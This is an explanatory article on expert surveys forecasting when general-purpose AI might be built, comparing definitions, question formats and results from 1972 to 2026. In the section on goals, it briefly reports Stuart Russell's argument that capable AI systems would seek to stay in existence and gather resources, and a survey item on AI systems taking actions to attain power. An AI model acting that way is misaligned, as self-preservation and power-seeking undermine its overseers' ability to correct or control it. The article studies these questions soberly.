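# Expert surveys on the chance of building general-purpose AI within decades

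## What kind of system do the surveys ask about, and how do people answer?

In expert surveys on general-purpose AI, AI researchers and other technologists estimate the chance that someone will build a machine able to reason and achieve results across all or nearly all domains, and when that might happen. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 such surveys, the first published in 1972. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The October 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they believe it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

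*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) contains a typical question. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 answers. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that could do the work of most human professions at least as well as a "typical human". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, then asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist. For each probability, respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

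Someone who answered a question of this kind in 2026 might write: 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2090.

### From three answers to a curve

The three probabilities are cumulative. The 50% for 2045 includes the 10% for 2030, so this person puts 10% on the years up to 2030, 40% on 2031 to 2045, 40% on 2046 to 2090, and the last 10% on everything later, including the possibility that nobody ever builds the machine. Plotted against time, the answers are three points on a rising line, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function and which we can call a probability curve. The curve can flatten but never fall, because a machine built by 2030 will also have been built by 2045.

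Not everyone answers in this way. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 participants because the probabilities fell for later dates. They discarded another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those respondents had apparently divided 100% among the dates. Others entered a calendar year instead of a number of years, which was easy to correct. The discarded answers were a small share of the 17,793 that the team checked, but they show that even people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences can find the format confusing.

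Three points leave gaps. To fill them, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, and the fitting procedure (least squares) picks the pair that makes the squared distances between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. For the person above, a very simple member of the family already comes close:

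P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/27.4), where t is the number of years after 2026.

This gives 14% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. It also gives a figure for every year the person did not mention, such as 28% by 2035 and 71% by 2060.

The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, in this case 2045. The person thinks the machine is as likely to arrive before then as to arrive later or never. Newspapers tend to misreport the median as the year in which experts "expect" the machine, but on the curve above, the chance that it arrives during 2045 itself is a little under 2%. An arrival in 2032 or 2070 would not prove the answer wrong.

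The median also doesn't show how spread out an opinion is. A second respondent who writes 2040, 2045 and 2050 has the same median date as the first, but the first gives a 10% chance to the next four years, while the second does not reach 10% until 2040. The 10% date may matter more than the median to anyone who has to prepare for the machine.

Median dates also move without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 2030 passes and the machine has not been built. The first respondent must now drop the 10% chance they gave to the years up to 2030 and scale the remaining 90% up to 100%. The chance of arrival by 2045 falls from 50% to 40/90, or 44%, and on the fitted curve the median moves from 2045 to 2049. A group whose median date becomes a few years later between two surveys has therefore not necessarily become more pessimistic about progress.

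Zhang and colleagues give another reason to work with whole curves. If a forecaster puts a high probability on an event by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a score based only on the first date counts the forecast as a bad miss, although most people would call it nearly right. A curve has a value for every date, so a score based on the whole curve can reflect how close the forecast was.

A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, but as Zhang and colleagues note, a respondent may well believe that the machine will never exist. In the Müller and Bostrom poll, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 90% question, against 7 for the 50% question. Someone who ticks "never" only for the 90% question thinks the machine is more likely than not to be built at some point, but gives more than a 10% chance that it never will be. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages,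 while Grace and colleagues entered them as 100 million years in the 2023 ESPAI. Neither treatment affects results near the median much when few people say "never", but probabilities for the distant future depend on choices like these.

Müller and Bostrom used a fixed-probabilities question, in which the survey supplies the probability and the respondent supplies the year. A fixed-years question supplies the years and asks for the probabilities, such as how likely the machine is to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. On the fitted curve, the person who answered 2030, 2045 and 2090 to the first form would have to answer 31%, 52% and 77% to the second. Both forms ask about points on the same curve, so the choice between them would make no difference for a perfectly consistent respondent. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that respondents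 to the 2016 ESPAI did not treat the two forms as equivalent. ESPAI gives each form to a random half of the participants and combines the results.

### The definitions

The definition of the system varies as much as the timing. A shared name doesn't guarantee a shared definition, since three different definitions have been called HLMI. The newest of the main surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. LEAP is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, and it repeatedly surveys the same experts, practised forecasters and members of the public. The table's wording for LEAP comes from the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

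| Survey and target | How much work | Compared with whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: HLMI | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No condition |
| ESPAI, 2016–2024: HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| ESPAI, 2016–2024: full automation of labor (FAOL) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
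| Zhang and colleagues, 2019: HLMI | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human paid to do the task | No condition |
| LEAP, April–May 2026: AGI | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in "every primarily non-physical occupation" | Better than the 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 level of performance | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labor |

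The exact wording matters in several of these rows. The abstract of *Forecasting AI Progress* describes the 2019 target as every or almost every task that humans can currently do, which sounds close to ESPAI's HLMI, but the question respondents saw was about 90% of economically relevant tasks. Only people recontacted from the 2016 ESPAI got the old "every task" wording. A footnote in the LEAP article describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile in the main text.

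Müller and Bostrom had doubts about their own wording. One expert wrote to them that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was. In hindsight, they thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most working people earn their living. The difference is considerable because a list contains many rare desk jobs, while a count of workers gives more weight to cleaning, driving and selling.

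For the 2016 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues defined HLMI by deliberately making Müller and Bostrom's definition stricter. They changed most professions to every task and "as well as" to "better", and added the condition on cost. They concluded that earlier surveys with easier definitions should, other things being equal, give earlier dates.

The logic behind that remark can be stated as a rule. If target A cannot be reached without target B also being reached, then for any date t

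P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t).

If anything that meets a harder target, A, also meets an easier one, B, then A cannot be more probable than B by any given date, and A's median date cannot be earlier than B's.

The rule applies most directly to ESPAI's own two targets, HLMI and FAOL. An occupation is, on the natural reading, a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL), so the median date for FAOL should be no later than the one for HLMI. But in December 2024 the median dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on a round with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. Grace and colleagues, who had seen the same pattern in every earlier round, call it surprising and do not claim to know the cause.

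The rule doesn't order other pairs of definitions, because each definition is harder to meet on one point and easier on another. LEAP's AGI definition leaves out physical work, such as plumbing and surgery. It also allows the machine to fail a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a human. But it compares the machine with a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, whereas ESPAI's phrase "better than human workers" could mean better than the average worker or the best one. The two groups answered different questions, so a gap of a few years between their dates is not evidence that they disagree.

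The 90% thresholds are also less demanding than they look. Zhang and colleagues' target could be met while nearly everyone still has a job, because a machine that performs 90% of the tasks in every occupation may still be unable to take over any occupation completely if the remaining tasks are essential. For example, accounting software might prepare every figure in a set of accounts but be unable to question the client about a missing invoice.

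If AGI is defined loosely enough, it may already exist. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This is a much lower bar than requiring the system to do every task that well. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the researchers answered that AGI already existed.

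### Feasible, available, in use

ESPAI's question about HLMI includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." It also tells respondents to set aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. For narrower tasks such as folding laundry, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, and tells respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. The FAOL definition also concerns feasibility, since it refers to machines that "could be built" for any occupation. A median date for FAOL is therefore not a forecast of mass unemployment in that year, because adoption would still depend on laws, habits, investment and the time it takes to manufacture millions of machines.

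Other surveys ask about stages after feasibility. For their narrower tasks, Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public", because outsiders can check a public achievement more easily than what a laboratory could do if it wanted to. Something achieved must have been feasible first, so the rule about harder targets applies again. When the 2019 respondents gave an earlier date for public achievement than the 2016 respondents had given for feasibility, opinion had really shifted. A later date would have been ambiguous, because respondents might have grown more doubtful or might only have allowed time for a laboratory to do what had become feasible.

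LEAP also requires its AGI to be commercially available, and its panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will arrive. This gives the question a clear way to be settled, which "every task" lacks, but it mixes a forecast about machines with a forecast about colleagues' opinions. If the panel is slow to recognize such a system, the recorded date will be later than the date the system went on sale.

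### What the dates take for granted

The Müller and Bostrom questionnaire and ESPAI's HLMI question both include the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Respondents are therefore meant to set aside futures in which, say, a great war or a collapse of the world economy halts research, and to give their probabilities for the rest. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes this condition in a note to its headline date, but people who quote the date seldom include the note.

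Suppose a respondent gives a 50% chance that the machine will arrive by 2045 if science continues undisturbed, but privately sees a 20% chance of a major disruption before then. The undisturbed futures contribute 0.8 × 50% = 40% to the overall probability. Unless the machine is just as likely to arrive by 2045 in the disturbed futures, the overall probability is below 50% and the median date is later than 2045. A reader who expects no disruption can use the survey date without adjusting it.

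The wording does not specify whether a government ban on training larger AI systems, or an agreement among the leading companies to slow down, would count as a "major negative disruption" of scientific activity. This ambiguity has become more important since 2012. Some respondents may exclude such futures while others include them, and readers cannot tell from the published answers who did which. The proviso also came before the HLMI question but not the FAOL question, so the answers for those two targets are not perfectly comparable, because the rule about harder targets holds when both probabilities rest on the same assumption.

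LEAP's condition is different. Panelists first give the probability that their fellow panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then name years assuming this happens. A panelist who answers 70% to the first question and gives 2060 as the median year in the second therefore assigns only a 0.7 × 50% = 35% chance to AGI arriving by 2060. The panelist's unconditional median is later, in the year when the conditional probability reaches about 71%. Comparing LEAP years with ESPAI years without this correction makes the LEAP panel look more confident than it is.

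### Performing tasks and pursuing goals

Every definition in the table describes what machines can do and how well, and two of the surveys also specify at what cost. It is easier to agree on what a machine can do at work than on what intelligence is, and Müller and Bostrom chose this kind of definition deliberately. They wrote that it is unclear what intelligence is or whether it can be measured on one scale, and that phrases such as "human-level intelligence" provoke resistance in some potential respondents. They also avoided existing terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these would have associated the questionnaire with particular camps.

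ESPAI's definitions refer to "machines" in the plural, and Zhang and colleagues refer to machines that are "collectively able" to do the work. A thousand separate systems, each able to do only one trade, could together satisfy these definitions even if none of them were a general-purpose system. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI and LEAP's AGI are each a single machine, so ESPAI's target is looser than theirs on this point, although it is otherwise stricter.

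The definitions also don't specify whether the machine has goals of its own. A machine that does whatever work people assign to it differs from an autonomous optimizer, which chooses its actions across many domains to achieve an aim of its own. The two are arguably similar, because "every task" includes running a company or leading a research program, and a machine that could do these would have to pursue an aim for months, make plans, and work around obstacles. But its aim would still come from the assignment, and it could stop when the work was done.

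The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and gather resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task. If he is right, a system with only an assigned goal may behave in many of the ways people fear from a machine with its own aims. In 2023, AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents whether Russell's argument points to an important problem, but this was a separate question with no date attached.

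The same survey separately asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Between 649 and 667 respondents answered each item in October 2023. Grace and colleagues report that "take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. A respondent could consistently expect HLMI before 2043 and think this trait unlikely.

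Critics have found the same gap in other definitions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, objects that the AGI definition on the forecasting website Metaculus includes robotics, which is lagging, but not "long-horizon agency", the ability to pursue a goal over a long time. A machine might meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

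The rule about harder and easier targets can't put HLMI and an autonomous optimizer in order, because neither implies the other. An HLMI date is therefore neither an earliest nor a latest date for an autonomous optimizer. A system might pursue an aim of its own across many domains before any machine can fold laundry or operate on a patient, and it would then arrive before HLMI. Specialized systems that follow instructions might also do every job in the economy without any of them being an autonomous optimizer.

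## What did experts answer in the polls from 1972 to 2019?

Before 2016, polls of experts on this subject were small, and each team wrote its own question. Most polls reached only people at one or two conferences. The dates below are what particular groups predicted at the time, and several have already passed.

### From the first poll to the AGI conferences

In 1972, a questionnaire went out to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, a common name for AI at the time. It asked how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie (1973) published the answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, but only as a graph. Stuart gives the numbers in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a blog post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala: nobody chose 5 years, one person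 chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50 and 26 chose more than 50. By his count, 63 people answered, and the median answer was 50 years, or about 2022.

Müller and Bostrom report nearly the same figures (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25) as percentages. These add up to 62 rather than 100, so they are probably numbers of people too, read off the graph slightly differently.

Accounts also differ on where the poll took place and who ran it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) says that Michie polled participants in a lecture series at University College London. Michie based the article on lectures given there in November 1972, but the article does not link the poll to the audience. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie even ran the poll. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie had first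 used the questionnaire in June 1972, at a small meeting on Lake Como about the social effects of machine intelligence. Each participant received one copy for the first day and another for the last. Michie then sent the same questions to the 67 computer scientists.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observes that these respondents don't seem especially optimistic, even though early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism. Stuart suggests this may be because experts who publish predictions on their own initiative expect AI sooner than experts whom a pollster approaches. Grace considers this idea worth taking seriously based on a single data point.

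Respondents to a 2006 poll were much more skeptical. The poll took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College fifty years after the meeting there that gave AI its name. Participants used wireless devices to vote on when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 23 said within 50 years, 50 said more than 50 years, and 50 said never. Müller and Bostrom obtained these unpublished results from the organizers.

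The wording probably explains some of the "never" votes. Someone could believe machines will do all human work and still deny that they will ever simulate grief or a sense of humor. On the same day, only 15 of 110 voters said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought.

The next two polls surveyed a very different group, participants in the AGI conferences, which bring together researchers who want the field to return from specialized problems to general intelligence. At the 2009 conference, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel collected signed paper questionnaires from 21 participants. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for AI passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a written conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.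 With so few respondents, two or three different answers could have moved any of these dates by years.

Sandberg and Bostrom polled the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011, this time anonymously, and 35 people (41% of those asked) answered. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence", assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median date was 2050. Müller and Bostrom note that many of the same people had attended the 2009 conference, and describe the 2011 group as "a bit more guarded". But Sandberg and Bostrom did not define "human-level" in the question, so the two polls may not have measured the same thing.

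### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample. They invited about 550 people from four groups:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most were theorists, often critical of claims that AI would make easy progress.
- AGI: participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work.
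- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

The table shows each group's median dates for HLMI, which in this poll meant a machine that could do most human professions.

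| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one invitation but counted their answers in every group they belonged to, so the 170 answers may come from fewer than 170 people.

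The groups' median dates for a 10% chance were within four years of each other, but their median dates for a 90% chance were spread over 28 years. The Greek researchers gave both the earliest 10% date and the latest 90% date, while the AGI group's three dates were closest together. A typical AGI researcher was therefore more confident than a typical member of the other groups that the machine would come within a lifetime, but hardly more likely to think it might come very soon.

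People usually quote this poll's pooled median of 2040 for a 50% chance. The AGI group's median was also 2040, while the other groups' medians fell between 2048 and 2050. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers because it was fairly large and the most willing to respond. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge the spread in their summary by giving the date as 2040 to 2050.

The shares of "never" answers (1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% for the three probabilities) fit poorly with the answers to an earlier question. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents tick the research approaches that might contribute most to such a machine, partly to make them think about what building it would involve. In the published results, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven answered "never" to the 50% question. Unless the published table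 contains an error, some respondents said that no method would help and then named a year anyway.

In answer to the same question, 46% of the AGI group ticked whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software, while nobody in TOP100 did. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave.

Müller and Bostrom tested whether skeptics had been less likely to respond by emailing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from PT-AI and TOP100 and urging them to answer. Of the three who did, the two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI gave a later 50% date than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three answers are too few to settle whether skeptics were underrepresented.

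They also wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. Their conclusion goes a little beyond their question. They write that experts expect AI to reach "overall human ability" by 2040 to 2050, but respondents gave dates for a machine that could do most professions, which is less than everything a human can do.

### Did the AGI researchers decide the result?

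In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title for distinguished researchers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, explains the suspicion behind the survey. People who work on general intelligence may be inclined to expect it early, so other AI researchers might give later dates than Müller and Bostrom's sample.

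Eighty Fellows replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Nobody chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

These answers are strong evidence against the claim that leading AI researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was likely by about 2040. They do not contradict Müller and Bostrom's dates, because Müller and Bostrom asked when AI would be able to do most professions as well as a typical human. That is a much easier target than superintelligence, which means outperforming the best human brains in practically every field. A person could consistently expect the first in 2040 and the second in 2070.

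Müller and Bostrom also asked their respondents how soon after HLMI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, which would make them superintelligent. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within 30 years. Someone who gave this answer and thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving by 2040 would have put the chance of superintelligence by 2041 well below 50%, and would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

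That option is also very broad. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Etzioni did not ask for probabilities, so a Fellow who saw a 30% chance of it within 25 years had to choose that answer too. Walsh suggests that the two polls look similar if one equates Etzioni's question with Müller and Bostrom's question about a 90% chance of HLMI, but adds that the ambiguous wording and coarse options make it hard to draw many conclusions.

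Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His question was about when superintelligence would arrive, so the results don't show whether the 54 Fellows who answered "more than 25 years" thought it was dangerous. Some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would have agreed with the title. In a signed comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton attributes the fear of AI largely to the sales of books and films.

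The objection to the sample was reasonable. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most cited authors gave a date of 2050, ten years later than the pooled result.

Walsh tested the same suspicion in a survey between 20 January and 5 February 2017. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and asked for the same three probabilities, which allowed a closer comparison. The respondents were 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

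The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers, who were not experts. For a 10% chance, the medians were 2035, 2033 and 2026, respectively. Walsh points out that Müller and Bostrom's respondents, whose medians were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2022 for a 10% chance, had answered more like his non-experts than like his experts.

The presence of AGI researchers explains only part of this gap. Walsh's AI experts gave a date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's full sample, and 11 years later than the most cited authors in that sample, who were hardly AGI enthusiasts. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the questionnaires. Walsh's respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. The average AI expert considered 31 of them at risk, and so had just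 thought about 39 jobs that machines would probably not take over soon. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had just looked through a list of promising research methods. Nobody has tested whether these earlier questions caused the difference.

Walsh's median dates for a 90% chance, 2109 for the AI experts and 2118 for the roboticists, are less reliable than the others. The last year on the form was 2100, followed only by "after 2100" and "never". Walsh says he interpolated between the two nearest dates, which does not work when there is no later date. A safer conclusion is that both medians fell after 2100.

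The readers were not a representative sample of the public either. They had clicked a link at the end of an article about an AI program that beat top poker players, and 85% of the website's readers had a university degree. Their answers show that one educated, interested audience expected HLMI about two decades sooner than the experts did. Walsh concluded that researchers should dampen public expectations, which assumes the experts were closer to the truth.

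### How much of the work, and by how many machines?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues addressed a limitation of earlier polls, which is that one date for one target gives little information about how progress might unfold. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly chosen attendees at two large conferences in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and at a smaller conference in Prague on human-level AI. They received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from Prague.

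The researchers avoided terms such as AGI and asked about "human tasks", meaning all the different tasks that people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. Some scenarios allowed many narrow systems to divide the tasks among them, while others required one broadly capable system to do them all.

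| Share of human tasks | Many narrow systems: median years to a 50% chance | One broad system: median years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

These respondents expected narrow systems to take twice as long to automate 99% of tasks as to automate 90%. Forecast dates can therefore be decades earlier when the definition requires "most" of the work than when it requires nearly all of it, even if all respondents hold the same view of AI.

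In the second comparison, respondents thought a single general-purpose system would take 7.5 years longer than a collection of narrow tools to reach 90% of tasks. At 99%, the two medians were the same, but in the aggregate forecasts, which combine every respondent's whole curve, the single system still came six years later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask for reasons in these questions, but respondents may have thought that narrow tools could not do the last few tasks, so somebody would have had to build a general system by then anyway.

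Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer of more than 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen of the 164 people gave such an answer for at least one scenario. All 15 did so for both 99% scenarios, but only five did so for the scenario in which machines do half of the tasks.

The AGI community again gave earlier dates. The Prague event included that year's AGI conference, part of the series where Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel had run their 2009 survey. In a statistical model that controlled for occupation, region and gender, Prague attendees gave roughly half as many years as the others for every scenario from 90% of tasks upward. Their 10% and 90% dates were also closer together. The AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's poll six years earlier had also given earlier dates and been more confident in them.

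### Asking the same people again

Each of these teams had asked different people, so none could tell whether anyone had changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues were able to track changes for a few dozen researchers. In September and October 2019, they ran two surveys at the same time (some respondents received a corrected version in March 2020, after a technical error).

The main survey went to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 524 who replied, 289 answered the HLMI question, which set the threshold at 90% of economically relevant tasks. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

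The 2019 survey also went to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Of the 84 who replied, 49 had given usable answers in both years to the same question, which used ESPAI's stricter "every task" definition. In 2016, this small group's aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2062. By 2019, that date had moved to 2076.

About three years of the 14-year shift may reflect only the three years that had passed without the machine being built. The other eleven years might mean that the researchers had become more doubtful, but 49 people are too few to tell. Zhang and colleagues used randomization tests, which measure how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, and found that the shift was not statistically significant. A test on so few people could easily miss a real 14-year shift, so the result doesn't prove that their views stayed the same.

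In the main survey, the predicted date barely changed between 2016 and 2019. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers with their own method, they got 2058, two years before the 2019 result. But the 2019 target was easier, so the 2019 date should have been earlier if researchers' views had stayed the same and they had paid attention to the wording. Either opinion had moved later, as in the small group, or respondents paid little attention to the exact definition.

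For 13 of 18 narrower milestones, however, the 2019 respondents gave an earlier date than those of 2016. The median date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for instance, moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' forecasts for these milestones and their forecasts for HLMI.

### Which dates can be compared?

| Poll | Answers | Target | 50% chance by |
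|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 63 | Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 (middle answer; no probabilities) |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | No date; 81% said more than 50 years or never |
| Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2009 | 21 | Third-grade exam; Turing test; Nobel-level research | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
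| Müller and Bostrom, Nov. 2012–May 2013, all | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| The same, TOP100 only | 29 | The same | 2050 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | No date; 92.5% said more than 25 years or never |
| Walsh, Jan.–Feb. 2017, AI experts | 200 | As in Müller and Bostrom | 2061 |
| The same, roboticists | 101 | The same | 2065 |
| The same, website readers | 548 | The same | 2039 |
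| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, July–Aug. 2018 | 164 | 90% of paid tasks, many systems | 2043 |
| The same | 164 | 99% of paid tasks, one system | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Sept.–Oct. 2019 | 289 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| The same, people recontacted from 2016 | 49 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2076 (2062 in 2016) |

Comparisons within a single poll are the safest, because everyone saw the same form at about the same time. In these comparisons, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than their colleagues, and Walsh's readers gave earlier dates than his experts. The two dates from the recontacted researchers can also be compared because the questions were similarly worded, though the group is small.

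Müller and Bostrom's poll is comparable to Walsh's because both used the same definition. The fairest comparison is between the TOP100 group, which gave 2050, and Walsh's AI experts, who gave 2061.

The 90% target of Gruetzemacher and colleagues is almost the same as that of Zhang and colleagues, and both teams drew many of their respondents from the 2018 ICML, but their dates are 17 years apart, 2043 and 2060. The Prague attendees made the 2043 date earlier. Zhang and colleagues also asked half of their respondents a fixed-years question, which tends to produce later dates, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only fixed probabilities for these scenarios. A difference of ten or fifteen years between two polls may therefore reflect only how the pollsters recruited people and phrased the question.

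Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys and found that most combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but that those made since 2016 mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. This apparent trend calls for the same caution. Experts may have come to expect AGI later, but pollsters had also switched from surveying people at AGI conferences to surveying researchers in the much larger field of mainstream machine learning.

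The results of Michie, AI@50 and Etzioni do not belong in any such trend, because their respondents chose a period without giving a probability, and the level of AI they were asked about ranged from adult human intelligence to something far beyond it.

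## What have the repeated surveys of published AI researchers found?

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. Its main advantage over the earlier polls is that its questions barely change. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer criticisms of the method, the rounds differ only in a few added questions and small edits that keep the descriptions of narrower tasks accurate. The strict definition of HLMI, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, has also stayed the same, so a new definition cannot explain a change in the HLMI date between rounds.

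### The four rounds

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by where they have published. For the first two rounds it wrote to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and Zhang and colleagues drew their 2019 sample from the same conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. People who publish at these venues do serious AI research, but they may not work on general-purpose systems or have any practice in forecasting.

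| Round | Asked | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait from the survey year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Mid-2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 years |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The respondent counts come from the AI Impacts website, and the sequence of dates comes from Portfolio. All the dates come from aggregate forecasts and assume that science continues without major disruption. The 2023 aggregate forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

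Fewer people answer any single question than respond to the survey round as a whole. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to a random 5% to 50% of participants. Because these smaller groups are chosen at random, they should still resemble the whole sample, though their answers will be somewhat noisier. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people shown a question answered it.

Accounts of the 2022 round differ by a year. Portfolio gives 2059, but the 2023 results imply 2060, because they describe the new date, 2047, as 13 years earlier than the previous one. Rounding could explain the difference. A wait of 37.5 years from the middle of 2022 would end at the turn from 2059 to 2060, so it could be reported as either year. This explanation is a guess, but the trend is the same whether or not it is right.

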